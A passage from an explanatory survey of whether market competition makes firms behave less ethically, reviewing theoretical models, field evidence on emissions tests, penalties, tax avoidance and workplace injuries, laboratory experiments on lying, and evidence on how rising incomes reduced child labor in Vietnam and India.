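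Customers leave a competitive firm more readily, but the firm earns less from each of them, so it loses less when one leaves. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model these two effects cancel out, so easier switching alone does not improve conduct. Publicity from rivals is more promising because it raises the chance that anyone finds out about misconduct.

A firm also can't lose more from a scandal than it would have earned honestly. Chen and colleagues define a loss of reputation as a loss of "quasi-rents," which are roughly the same as rents. Suppose a child labor scandal puts customers off as much as a $3 price rise would. A workshop earning $5 a pair with adult workers can win its customers back by charging $3 less, so the scandal costs it $3 a pair for as long as people remember. A workshop earning only 50 cents a pair would close, losing just 50 cents a pair, which is a weak threat compared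 with the $2 a pair it can save by using child labor until someone finds out.

Banking regulators have debated a similar problem. As Thanassoulis recounts, Michael Keeley proposed in 1990 that banks avoid excessive risks because they fear losing their license and the future profits that come with it. Allowing new banks to open would reduce those profits and give banks less reason to protect the license. Keeley found that American banks took more risks when investors expected lower profits from them, though later studies disagree about whether the pattern holds.

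Competition could also improve conduct by reducing managerial slack, the carelessness that managers can get away with when profits come easily. Dewatripont and Tirole mention two reasons from earlier research. Owners can compare a manager's results with those of rivals, and managers work harder when they fear bankruptcy. But effort may pay off less when a firm sells less, and more effort helps only if the misconduct comes from neglect, such as failing to repair a dangerous machine. Pressure to cut costs may make a manager more likely to hire children because their wages are lower. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competition can lead managers to put short-term results ahead of obeying the rules.

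### When other people share the cost

An ethical firm has the best chance of surviving competition if its workers, investors and customers help pay for its ethics. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, workers may accept lower wages from a firm they approve of, and investors may accept lower returns. Suppose that hiring adults instead of children adds $2 to the cost of a pair of shoes. If the firm refuses child labor, the adults would accept $1 less per pair, investors would give up 50 cents, and customers would pay 75 cents more. Together they contribute $2.25, so even an owner who doesn't care about ethics would hire adults, as he would if customers alone paid a large enough premium.

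Competition doesn't reduce these contributions, because a firm that switched to child labor would lose them. If any one group dropped out in this example, the other two wouldn't cover the $2, and the owner would have to pay the difference from her own income. All three groups also need to know who made the shoes. Dewatripont and Tirole point out that customers who can't observe child labor behave as if they didn't care about it.

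A firm could use this support to stand out from its rivals by selling to people who will pay more for shoes made by adults. This gives the firm some protection against falling prices, but only as long as rivals can't falsely make the same claim.

| Assumption | Effect of stronger competition on conduct | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Owners give up less for ethics as their income falls | Worse | Shleifer |
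| The fine is fixed, and more firms enter | Better | Baumann and Friehe |
| The fine is proportional to profit, in the circle model | Worse | Baumann and Friehe |
| Conviction costs a share of profit, and guilt grows with the number of people harmed | Worse in mass markets, better in niche markets | Thanassoulis |
| Guilt is a fixed amount, and there are many small firms | No misconduct | Thanassoulis |
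| Concern for ethics doesn't depend on income, and prices can move | None | Dewatripont and Tirole |
| Prices are fixed | Worse if customers want unethical conduct, better if they want ethical conduct | Dewatripont and Tirole |
| Ethical suppliers can't cover their costs, and customers want unethical conduct | Worse | Dewatripont and Tirole |
| Exposure drives away customers, workers and investors | Better, if the firm has rents to lose | Chen and colleagues, with the condition about rents added |

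## Do firms facing more competition break more rules?

In theory, competition could make conduct worse, better or no different, so economists have turned to records of vehicle tests, penalties, tax payments and workplace injuries. Firms hide their misconduct, so researchers have to infer it or rely on the cases that officials catch. Firms in crowded markets also differ from other firms in ways that have nothing to do with competition, so simply comparing the two groups can be misleading.

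### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, by Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), covers 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so some garages attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A garage can earn far more from a loyal customer's repairs than from the test fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, costs more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of that after direct costs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year.

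Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. They couldn't see cheating directly, so they looked for garages that passed more cars than the make, model, age and mileage of those cars would predict. Each extra rival raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Of every 10,000 cars tested, about 700 normally fail, and one more rival nearby means about nine of those pass instead. The effect is small, although the first rival seems to matter about three times as much as the average one. Over four years, the effect adds up to about 39,000 extra passes.

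Garages choose where to open, so something else about areas with many garages might explain the pattern. To test this, the researchers looked at 442 facilities that inspect only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities. These facilities have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

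Another check uses a quirk in the rules. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which stay unset until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two unset indicators, but newer cars with only one, so it was easier to pass older cars dishonestly. An extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. This is good evidence of cheating, but part of the difference may reflect the cars' age, because the newest cars rarely fail anyway and leniency would change few of their results.

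New garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones. They had good reason to worry, since 40% of them closed within a year and another 34% in the year after. Bennett and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that entrants lead the "race to the bottom". A new garage with no rivals had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than an established one. By their estimates, it would need more than four nearby rivals to become equally lenient, and most garages have fewer.

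The researchers acknowledge that they can't definitively show that competition caused the extra passes. They suggest that these passes added as much pollution as a million more cars, but that estimate is even less certain. It assumes that each wrongly passed car pollutes about 20 times as much as an average one, which only the worst 1% of cars do.

The evidence from garages supports a variant of Shleifer's argument, in which a firm that refuses to break the rules loses customers instead of facing higher costs. Falling prices can't explain why owners give in, because the state fixes the price. The result fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction for markets like this one.

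Bennett and colleagues cite two similar findings. When a third agency began rating corporate bonds, ratings rose, which pleased the companies that paid for them but gave investors less accurate information. Competing liver-transplant centers admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. This did little harm to patients overall because the centers' exaggerations cancelled out.

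### Penalties against American companies

Chen and colleagues studied many kinds of misconduct, from unsafe workplaces to fraud, and found the opposite. Their sample contains 8,427 listed American companies between 2000 and 2018, excluding banks and utilities. They took the offenses from Violation Tracker, a database of penalties and settlements of at least $5,000 compiled mainly from federal agency records.

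The measure of competition, called fluidity, comes from the product descriptions in companies' annual reports. A company scores highly if its description uses many of the words that its rivals have recently added or dropped. For example, if several electronics firms started to mention noise-canceling headphones, fluidity would rise for a company that already sells them, because its rivals are moving into its market.

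In the third of the sample with the lowest fluidity, 17% of companies had at least one violation in a given year, compared with 7.4% in the third with the highest. Some of this gap reflects size, since the companies with violations were on average about nine times as large as the others. The pattern remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for size, debt, profitability, industry and year. It also appeared when they measured competition by how much a few firms dominate an industry's sales, and when they counted federal lawsuits instead of penalties.

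They calculate that penalties are 31.5% lower when fluidity is one standard deviation higher, a common measure of a typical difference between firms. Compounding the same estimate, as their logarithmic model requires, gives about 28%. Neither percentage is very reliable, because about 88% of the observations have no penalty, and the method handles these by adding one dollar to every penalty, which makes percentages hard to interpret. Before any adjustment, the average penalty in dollars was only about 6% lower in the most competitive third than in the least competitive.

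#### What happened after tariff cuts

To get better evidence of causation, Chen and colleagues studied 36 large cuts in American import tariffs, each at least three times the usual cut in that industry. A tariff cut exposes firms to foreign rivals, and a single company has little control over its timing. They compared companies in the affected industries with others, from three years before each cut to three years after. Penalties fell by about 19% in the affected industries relative to the rest. The difference became statistically significant only in the second and third years. When the researchers randomly assigned imaginary tariff cuts to industries, they found no effect.

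The main result is barely statistically significant, and the researchers do not claim that it proves cause. Tariff cuts could also reduce violations without improving anyone's conduct. Workplace safety offenses make up about 40% of the violations in the sample, and a company that closes its foundry because of cheap imports can no longer break safety rules there.

#### Do customers and workers punish misconduct?

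Chen and colleagues tested their view that misconduct costs a firm more when people can easily leave it. In the 30 days after a violation became public, shares of firms in the most competitive third fell about 0.9% relative to the return expected from market movements, compared with about 0.3% for firms in the least competitive third. The difference is modest but in the direction they expected.

Their evidence on sales is less convincing. In competitive markets, the sales of companies with violations grew about 18 percentage points more slowly than those of other companies, while in less competitive markets the gap was about one point. But companies in competitive markets grew much faster to begin with, and those with violations grew at about the same rate as companies in less competitive markets. Customers might have left the companies with violations, or those companies might have been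 large, mature ones in markets full of fast-growing young ones. The researchers adjusted for size and growth prospects but not for age.

Companies under more competitive pressure were also more likely to tie executives' pay to social or environmental goals, and they reported fewer injuries. Chen and colleagues say these companies also spent more on safety, but they estimated this from overhead spending that sales couldn't explain, which could have gone to many other things. Competition made no difference to ratings of companies' good works, such as community programs.

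### Hidden profits and lower taxes

Tax avoidance is closer to Shleifer's original argument, because it saves the firm money and customers don't need to know about it. Cai, Liu and Xiao, in *Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?*, studied more than 20,000 large and medium-sized industrial firms in China between 1995 and 2002. They start from Shleifer's argument but give a different reason why competition would encourage tax avoidance. A firm that hides profit pays less tax and can spend the savings on advertising, research or discounts. Its rivals then fall behind unless they do the same. This explanation doesn't require owners to care less about honesty when they are poorer.

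No one can observe a firm's true profit, so Cai and colleagues estimated it from government statistics by subtracting wages, materials and other costs from the value of what the firm produced, then compared the estimate with the profit the firm reported. When estimated profit rose by one yuan, reported profit rose by only 0.29 yuan on average. The two methods count sales and costs at different times, so this gap alone doesn't prove cheating. The researchers therefore asked whether the gap was larger in more competitive industries.

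In an industry where the number of firms was one standard deviation higher, reported profit rose by about 0.25 yuan instead of 0.29, a drop of 13%. Other measures of competition gave drops of between 7% and 18%. The largest drop comes from measuring competition by low average profit margins, which Cai and colleagues admit is their most controversial measure. Private and collectively owned firms, which had more trouble getting loans and fair treatment from officials, reported about 18% less profit than similar firms of other kinds.

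The conclusion assumes that competition doesn't affect the honest part of the gap between production and reported profits. If firms in crowded industries struggled to sell what they made, their reported profits would lag behind their production without any cheating. Cai and colleagues checked inventories, debts and depreciation, and found that none varied much with competition. In a later journal article, *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2009), two of these researchers, Cai and Liu, also used policy changes and instrumental variables, a method that relies only on changes in competition that come from outside the firms studied. They still found that firms in more competitive markets avoided more tax.

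Pittman and Podolski (2020) found a similar effect from imports in *Foreign Competition and Tax Avoidance*. A one-standard-deviation increase in import competition reduces the share of profit that firms pay in tax by 9%, so a firm that would normally pay 20% would pay about 18%. The effect was strongest in firms that had trouble raising money, which fits the Chinese results. Much of this tax planning may be legal, so whether it counts as unethical is a matter of opinion.

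The relationship may also reverse when competition becomes intense. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Two Faces of Product Market Competition and Tax Avoidance*, find that tax avoidance first rises and then falls as competition increases. They suggest that competition makes managers look harder for savings, because they are more afraid of being punished for poor results, but also makes each saving worth less to shareholders. If they are right, two studies could reach opposite conclusions just because one looked at moderately competitive industries and the other at very competitive ones.

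Hiding profit is the opposite of inflating earnings, which is one of Shleifer's cases. Chen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on inflated earnings. They found that companies facing more competition were more likely to hire one of the four largest accounting firms, whose audits have a better reputation. But a company might hire a well-known auditor to reassure investors without becoming any more honest.

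### Injuries at work

Safety equipment and training cost money, so a firm under pressure may cut them. In *The effects of import competition on worker health*, McManus and Schaur (2016) tested this using the rapid growth of Chinese exports to the United States between 1996 and 2007. They used injury records that workplaces had filed with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and found that injury rates rose in the industries that competed with the imports.

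Temple University's Fox School of Business (2025) describes a study by Connie Mao and co-authors that reached the same conclusion from OSHA records for 2002 to 2011, using instrumental variables. Firms facing more Chinese competition lost revenue and market share and spent less on safety. The effect was weaker in firms whose products differed more from their rivals'. Shleifer would expect this, since a distinctive product usually lets a firm charge more and earn rent.

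But the owner's choices may not explain all of the injuries. Mao also found that heavy drinking increased, especially among men, and suggests that workers afraid of losing their jobs followed safety procedures less carefully. So injury rates can rise even if a firm breaks no rules.

Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, report the opposite pattern. Industries facing more import competition had lower injury rates and a larger share of safe jobs. Both results could be right if imports eliminate the most dangerous jobs. In a made-up industry, 100 foundry workers have 10 injuries a year and 100 assembly workers have two, so the overall rate is 6 per 100 workers. Imports then close most of the foundries, leaving 25 foundry workers, and the remaining firms cut back on safety. The injury rate rises to 12 per 100 in the foundries and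 3 per 100 in assembly. Both kinds of work have become more dangerous, but with six injuries among 125 workers, the overall rate has fallen to 4.8.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Measure of competition | Measure of misconduct | Who bears the harm | With more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Customer-Driven Misconduct* | Rivals within 0.2 miles | Unusually high pass rates | People who breathe the air | Worse |
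| Chen and colleagues | Rivals' changes to their products; tariff cuts | Recorded penalties | Customers, workers and others | Better |
| Cai and colleagues | Number of firms, concentration, profit margins | Profit missing from reports | The government | Worse |
| McManus and Schaur | Chinese imports | Injuries | Workers | Worse |
| Lai and colleagues | Imports | Injuries across an industry | Workers | Better |

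One reason for the disagreement is that violations differ in whom they benefit. Competition makes it easier for a driver with a polluting car to find a lenient garage, but also for a cheated customer to find an honest firm. When a firm hides profit from the tax office, most customers have no reason to care.

This only partly explains Chen and colleagues' result. If competition works by letting victims leave, it should do more to prevent offenses against customers than to prevent pollution, which mostly harms people who don't deal with the company. Yet the link between competition and fewer violations was about as strong for environmental offenses as for those against customers, as far as the estimates can be compared. Investors also reacted no more strongly to environmental offenses in competitive markets than elsewhere.

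Visibility and enforcement also matter. Violation Tracker contains only the offenses that officials caught. If inspectors pay more attention to large companies that dominate their markets, those companies will have more recorded violations even if they behave no worse than others. The emissions and tax researchers looked for hidden misconduct in places where firms faced little risk. New York suspended or revoked the licenses of 175 testing facilities in 2010, about 1.5% of the total. Cai and colleagues describe China's tax authorities as inexperienced and note that auditors who examined 788 companies found 11.89 billion yuan in unpaid tax in 2003. A large American company with a brand to protect and several federal agencies watching it faces much more risk.

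The measures of competition also capture different things. Shleifer's argument depends on falling prices. Fluidity measures how quickly rivals are changing their products, and a software company can face many new products and still earn high profits. Chinese imports put more direct pressure on prices. This may explain why Chen and colleagues found fewer injuries where fluidity was higher, while Mao found more injuries where imports were higher, although both used OSHA records ending in 2011. But tariff cuts should lower prices too, and Chen and colleagues still found fewer penalties when tariffs were cut. The closing of dangerous workplaces might explain some of that, but they didn't test it.

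None of this research measures how much income an owner would give up to avoid a practice, so it can't show whether falling income weakened anyone's principles. The most relevant evidence is that firms short of money avoided more tax and that firms with distinctive products had smaller increases in injuries. Both findings fit the idea that rents help firms behave well. But a firm short of money also gains more from each dollar it saves, which could explain its behavior even if its owner's principles never changed.

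## Do people behave less ethically in competitive laboratory markets?

In a laboratory, researchers can decide at random who has to compete, so the two groups don't differ systematically beforehand. They can also set the gain from cheating, so they know the exact cost saving. And they can measure how common lying is without identifying who lied. Suppose 100 people each roll a die in private and earn money for reporting a six. If everyone is honest, about 17 should report one, so if 40 do, many of them lied.

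### Firms that report their own costs

One experiment resembles the shoe example. Subjects ran imaginary firms that sold to a computer for up to A$1.50 a unit. For some subjects, the computer drew the cost of making a unit. Others rolled a die and reported the cost themselves, which could be as low as 20 cents. Reporting a lower cost raised a firm's profit, so a subject could save money by lying about the roll, much as a workshop does by hiring children.

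At first every subject was a monopolist. Among the 184 who reported their own costs, 45% averaged a lower cost over the first 20 rounds than anyone whose costs came from the computer. Yet only six claimed the lowest possible cost every time. Lying was safe and profitable, so the others apparently gave up some money to be honest, or at least less dishonest.

Some subjects then competed in pairs. Under weak competition, the firm with the higher price could still sell something, while under strong competition the cheaper firm took all the customers. Other subjects stayed monopolists but saw another firm's reported costs, so the comparison accounts for the effect of seeing what others report.

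Subjects lied more when they competed, although not all of the differences were statistically significant. This is surprising because a monopolist had more to gain from lying, since he could keep the whole saving, while a competitor had to pass some of it on in lower prices. Lying also made competition fiercer. Competing firms charged less when subjects could lie than when a computer drew their costs, even after allowing for the difference in costs.

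So competition and cheating reinforced each other, as Shleifer's argument implies. It is less clear why the subjects cheated. Competition cut their income, so they may have felt less able to afford honesty, but they may also have lied to beat the person they were playing against.

The lies in this experiment cost customers nothing, because the customers were a computer. *Trust me* (2022) describes a market in which sellers send buyers messages about the quality of their goods. It reports that sellers of low-quality goods lied more when they competed, including those who strongly disliked lying. Buyers more or less trusted the messages, and both sides ended up worse off than without competition.

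*The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020) tested whether reputation keeps sellers honest, using a repeated investment game where the investor could later detect some lies but not others. Reputation led people to switch to lies they could deny, and competition without reputation led them to tell more detectable lies. Competition helped more in an experiment where sellers could withhold information but couldn't lie about it. Sellers with rivals disclosed more, and the people relying on them did better. Lying, which was the cheaper way to compete in the other two markets, was impossible in this one.

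### Markets and mice

The best-known experiment on this subject is by Falk and Szech (2013), who asked participants whether they would give up money to prevent the death of a mouse. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) report in *Competition and moral behavior* that more people gave up money when they decided alone than when they competed in a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both make offers. They add that later experiments with other designs have cast doubt on how robust the result is and what it means.

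One difficulty is that a market differs from a private decision in several ways at once. A deal takes two people, so each can blame the other for the mouse's death. Traders can also see from the offers that others are willing to let a mouse die. Shleifer's argument is about pressure from rivals, but either of these could weaken someone's scruples without it.

### Cheating in tournaments

Many experiments replace the market with a tournament, in which people earn more by outperforming someone else. Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, gave people a task and let them report their own results. People randomly assigned to a tournament were more dishonest. When people could choose how to be paid, the more dishonest ones chose the tournament more often. If the same is true of business, some of the misconduct in competitive trades occurs because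 those trades attract more dishonest people.

*The Distinct Impact of Information and Incentives on Cheating* (Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval, 2021) compares people who were paid for each point on a reported die roll with people in two-player tournaments. A later version of the study, *Competition, Information, and the Erosion of Morals*, reports that people lied more in the tournament only if both players could cheat. This fits Shleifer's account of reluctant owners. If the players had cared only about winning, they should have lied just as much against someone who couldn't cheat.

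#### Managers who can break the law

In *Whistleblowing and competition*, Ioannidis (2025) studied 240 people at laboratories in Birmingham and Cambridge. Each session had six members of the public and three firms, each with a manager and two employees. The employees added up numbers to earn a surplus for their firm, usually 120 points, and the manager kept half of it. A manager could double the surplus by solving three of six multiplication problems or by "breaking the law," which always worked but took 20 points from each member of the public. An employee could give up 25 points to report the manager, who then lost 70.

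In half of the sessions, three firms competed. The one with the largest surplus gained another 50%, and the other two lost 25%. Competition made breaking the law more profitable. Without it, a manager who couldn't do the multiplication would raise his share of the surplus from 60 points to 120 by breaking the law. With it, he would raise his expected share from 45 to 120 if both rivals had doubled their surplus, and from 60 to 180 if neither had.

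Managers broke the law in 8.3% of decisions without competition and 22.6% with it, a difference that just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Employees were willing to report a lawbreaking manager 30.7% of the time without competition and 25.7% with it, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Ioannidis concludes that there is little evidence that competition affects unethical behavior. That seems right for the employees, but the managers' lawbreaking nearly tripled. Only 48 managers took part, each making 12 decisions, so a few persistent lawbreakers could account for much of the gap. After adjusting for differences between participants, the estimated increase in lawbreaking was about 15 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 30.

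Even a clear increase in cheating wouldn't show that competition had weakened the managers' principles, because competition also made cheating more profitable. Competition mostly moved money from losing firms to winning ones rather than making managers poorer as a group, as falling prices would. Every manager also had a fixed income of 120 points.

### Does competition change what people think is right?

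Ioannidis also asked participants how acceptable they found each action. Those who had competed judged lawbreaking and silence about it no more leniently than those who hadn't. But managers who had competed expected managers to break the law in 31% of decisions, while those who hadn't expected 20%. People who thought a kind of misconduct was common were generally more likely to engage in it. They may have been following what they took to be normal practice, or assuming that others were like themselves.

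Niek Hoogervorst and Pieter Desmet studied how competition affects people's judgment of misconduct. According to HR Dive (2016), their participants were 673 managers, a more relevant group than the usual students. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Why unethical practices go unpunished in competitive markets* describes how they told some participants that their imaginary insurance firm had a stable market and others that it faced strong competition. The second group was more likely to condone selling clients more insurance than they needed, provided it was profitable. However, the participants were judging an invented case, and condoning misconduct is easier than committing it.

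In *Markets, Morality, and Economic Growth*, Daniel Chen (2016) hired online workers to enter data and paid them either per piece or by rank. He then asked whether they would kill one person to save five, in some versions by pushing someone in front of a trolley. Workers paid by rank were more likely to refuse on principle, except in rich countries, where they were less likely to. Chen suggests that competition feels unfair to people who aren't used to it, and that this puts them in a mood to reject harmful acts, while people in rich countries may enjoy it. Most people consider refusing more moral, but many philosophers don't, so it is hard to say whether competition made anyone less ethical.

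### Forty-five experiments on one question

These experiments differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Huber and colleagues therefore asked research teams to each design an experiment testing the same question, whether competition affects moral behavior. Of the 95 teams that submitted a design, the organizers picked 50 at random, and 45 of those delivered working software. Each experiment had to compare a group that competed with one that didn't, pay participants real money and deceive no one. The teams otherwise decided for themselves what counted as competition and moral behavior.

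The organizers ran all 45 experiments online in January 2022, with 18,123 participants, about 400 in each. They assigned people to experiments at random, so systematic differences between participants can't explain differences between the results. They also published their analysis plan beforehand and reported every result, which avoids the bias that arises when researchers publish only the experiments that worked.

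The designs varied widely, as three of them show.

| Task | What competition added | Measure of moral behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Solve puzzles and report the score, for 10p a puzzle | A 70p bonus for reporting more than another participant | How far people exaggerated their score |
| Move sliders to the middle of a line | A £10 prize for the best of 25 people | How much of 50p people then gave to charity |
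| Turn words into numbers | Symbolic medals for rank in a group of four | Whether people then paid a little to raise or cut the others' money |

On average, people behaved slightly worse when they competed. The effect was −0.086 in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If moral behavior followed a bell curve, the typical competitor would have behaved better than about 47% of the people who didn't compete, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. A difference this large would be unlikely if competition had no effect (*p* = 0.004), and the estimate hardly changed when the organizers used each team's own method of analysis.

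The organizers also checked whether people dropped out of the competing and non-competing groups at different rates, which can distort a comparison. This happened in four designs, and excluding them shrank the effect to about −0.066. There was no clear evidence of an effect among the half of the designs that the teams rated highest for quality.

#### How much the design mattered

Seven of the 45 experiments gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, and two gave similar evidence that it made them behave better. The results of the other 36 were unclear. The results varied much more than chance would explain with about 400 participants per experiment. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve with that average and spread,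 competition would improve behavior in about three out of ten designs.

So a single experiment is weak evidence about competition in general, however well the researchers run it. More participants would make the estimate for that design more precise, but a different design might give a different answer. Huber and colleagues calculate that even with an unlimited number of participants, an experiment picked at random from designs like these could find an effect anywhere from −0.415 to 0.246. The experiments with Falk and Szech's mice, Ioannidis's managers and the firms that reported their own costs each used one design, and no one knows where in that range those designs fall. Even within Ioannidis's experiment, competition reduced whistleblowing in the Birmingham laboratory but not in the Cambridge one, though he notes that this may be noise.

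Huber and colleagues sorted the experiments by the kind of moral behavior, by whether winning brought money, and by whether behaving badly helped people win. Together these features explained only 6.4% of the variation in results. The last one matters most for Shleifer's argument, in which owners adopt an unethical practice because their rivals gain from using it. Bad behavior could affect who won in 26 designs but not in the other 19, and the effect of competition did not detectably differ between the two groups. That counts somewhat against the argument, but Huber and colleagues warn that 45 designs are too few to detect such differences reliably.

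Whether people won or lost may also matter. In The Conversation (2023), one of the teams reported that the losers of its number-guessing game became more dishonest, with an effect of −0.34, while the winners didn't change. If losing made them poorer, this would resemble the income channel, but they may instead have felt cheated. No one had replicated the result at the time, and Schurr and Ritov (2016) had reported that winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior.

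### What these experiments leave out

Most of these experiments test something narrower than Shleifer's theory, or different from it. Medals, bonuses and prizes create rivalry, but they don't push prices towards the cost of production. Of these experiments, the one with self-reported costs comes closest to doing that.

The stakes are also small. Participants in Ioannidis's experiment earned £11.21 on average for about 75 minutes, and the charity design asked people to divide 50p. Someone who won't lie for 50p might lie to save a business, and a person willing to exaggerate a puzzle score, which harms almost no one, might never hire a child.

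Participants in these experiments are mostly students or people who take part in online studies for pay. Huber and colleagues recruited English speakers through a single website; a third were from Britain, and 39% were students. The participants competed against strangers they would never meet again. The workshop owners in Shleifer's examples often know their rivals, and they have had years to get used to the practices of their trade.

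No one in these experiments could go bankrupt either. A manager who refused to break the law still had his fixed income, and a firm that reported its costs honestly returned to the market in the next round. The experiments therefore can't test whether competition spreads unethical practices by driving ethical firms out of business. Sessions of about an hour are also too short to show whether customers, laws and norms eventually curb these practices, which Shleifer expects to take much longer.

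## Do rising incomes make the practices decline?

Shleifer hopes the practices will decline in the long run. He argues that competition makes firms innovate, which makes society richer, and that richer people pay more for ethical conduct and change their views of what is ethical. For the claim about changing views, he relies on Benjamin Friedman, who argues that as societies grow richer, tribal loyalties give way to more universal ethics based on cooperation and inclusion.

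Shleifer offers no evidence for the first step, which is plausible but may not hold for every degree of competition. A firm whose rivals copy its products immediately may never earn back what it spent on research.

The second step is easier to test, at least for child labor, because governments have surveyed families for decades about their spending and their children's work.

### Why poor families send children to work

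Basu and Van (1998), in *The Economics of Child Labor*, assume that parents send their children to work only when the family's other income is very low. They call this the luxury axiom, because poor families can't afford to give their children free time. They point out that children of better-off parents seldom work, even in very poor countries. In late nineteenth-century Philadelphia, children were less likely to work the more their fathers earned, and more likely to work if their fathers lost their jobs. Basu and Van also assume that adults can do the work that children do.

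These assumptions mean that the same town can end up with or without child labor. A made-up town has 100 families, each with one adult and one child. The adults always work. A child does half as much work as an adult and earns half as much. Each family needs $4 a day, and parents keep their child at home if the adult's wage covers that. If only the adults work, labor is scarce and they earn $5 a day, so the children stay home. If all the children work too, the adult wage falls to $3, so their parents keep sending them to work.

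Either situation can last. No family needs a child's wages when the adult wage is $5, but every family does when it is $3, and the child's $1.50 then brings the family's income to $4.50. The families would be better off if all the children stayed at home, but one family keeping its child at home would leave the adult wage at about $3.

Growth can change which of the two situations is possible. If workers become more productive, employers pay more at every level of employment.

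| Town | Adult wage if children stay at home | Adult wage if children work | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $3.50 | $1.50 | Children work |
| Middling | $5 | $3 | Either |
| Richer | $6.50 | $4.50 | Children stay at home |

If the middling town is stuck with child labor, growth doesn't reduce it at first. The adult wage can rise from $3 to $3.99 and all the children will still be working. At $4 they all stop working, and the adult wage jumps to $6 because labor is scarcer. In reality, the change would be more gradual because families differ in what they need.

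Basu and Van suggest that Britain may have gone through these three stages in the nineteenth century. In 1851, when they think either outcome was possible, 36.6% of boys aged 10 to 14 in England and Wales worked. A ban on child labor would matter most at this stage, because it could move the country to the better outcome.

Employers in this model don't save money by hiring children, because a child is paid half as much as an adult and does half as much work. If children were paid any less, firms would compete for them until their pay rose. So an owner who refuses to hire children loses nothing, but he doesn't reduce child labor either. In the town where everyone works, if firms producing two thirds of the output employed only adults, the remaining firms would still have jobs for every child. Hiring children would save money, as in the shoe example, only if something kept their pay down, such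 as a shortage of employers willing to hire them.

### What happened as Vietnam grew richer

Between 1993 and 1997, Vietnam's income per person grew by 6% to 7% a year, and child labor fell by 28%. Edmonds (2003), in *Does Child Labor Decline with Improving Economic Status?*, used surveys of the same 3,347 households in 1993 and 1998 to estimate how much of the fall was associated with rising living standards. He measured living standards by each household's spending per person, since many families had no regular wages to count.

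Edmonds estimated how child labor varied with household spending in 1993. If 35% of children worked in households that spent $80 a person and 25% in those that spent $130, he would predict that a child's chance of working fell from 35% to 25% when the household's spending rose from $80 to $130 a person. He compared such predictions with what families reported in 1998.

Higher spending accounted for 59% of the fall in child labor. Among households that rose out of poverty, child labor fell by about 13 percentage points, and higher spending accounted for 80% of that. Among households already above the poverty line, it accounted for less than half. In households that spent less than about $65 a person per year, too little to buy enough food, child labor hardly varied with spending. It fell fastest with spending around the official poverty line of about $106. This is roughly what Basu and Van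 would expect, because extra income changes a parent's decision only when the family is close to having enough.

Edmonds doesn't claim that higher incomes caused the fall, because children's earnings help pay for what a family spends, so income and child labor affect each other. But his predictions use only the pattern from 1993, so later changes in schools, laws or technology can't explain why they succeed. Those changes may explain much of the other 41% of the fall. He also found that child labor generally rose in poor households that became poorer, though there were too few for a reliable estimate.

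Most of these children worked on the family farm. Even among 15-year-olds in 1993, fewer than 10% worked for pay outside the household. The study therefore provides good evidence about parents, but little evidence about whether a shoe workshop owner becomes more scrupulous as he gets richer.

Trade contributed to the fall in child labor. According to Edmonds and Pavcnik's *Does Globalization Increase Child Labor?*, a rise in the price of rice can account for almost half of the fall. That share overlaps with the 59%, since families who sold rice became richer when its price rose.

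### Tariff cuts in India

Competition can raise some families' incomes and hold back others', as India's experience shows. In 1991, during a balance of payments crisis, the government agreed with the International Monetary Fund to cut import tariffs sharply. Edmonds, Pavcnik and Topalova (2007), in *Trade Adjustment and Human Capital Investments*, compared rural districts whose workers had depended more on protected industries with districts whose workers had depended on them less. They used surveys from 1987–88 and 1999–2000 that cover more than 95,000 children aged 10 to 14.

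Across rural India, the share of children in this age group who worked and did not go to school fell from more than a third in 1983 to 14% in 1999–2000. In the districts that lost the most protection, child labor and poverty fell more slowly, and school attendance rose less. The researchers found no such pattern before the reform, which makes it less likely that these districts were already falling behind for other reasons.

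Many of the children kept out of school weren't earning anything. More of them did housework, and more neither worked nor studied. Edmonds and colleagues think parents were mainly saving on books, uniforms and other schooling costs. In the published version, Edmonds, Pavcnik and Topalova (2010) add that girls bore more of the burden than boys.

This resembles Shleifer's income channel, except that it works through parents instead of owners. Foreign competition held back parents' incomes, and they gave up something they wanted for their children. The long-run argument requires the national gains from trade to outweigh such losses, and a comparison between districts can't show whether they did. Using their estimates for the whole country, the researchers calculate that falling poverty explains about a third of the drop in child labor during the 1990s and half of the rise in schooling.

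### When better pay draws children in

Growth also creates jobs that children can do. Suppose a father earns $5 a day and his daughter could earn $1 picking coffee. If his pay rises to $7, the family needs her dollar less. If instead the price of coffee jumps and she could earn $3, the family gives up three times as much by keeping her in school. Economists call the first change an income effect and the second a substitution effect, and a boom usually brings both.

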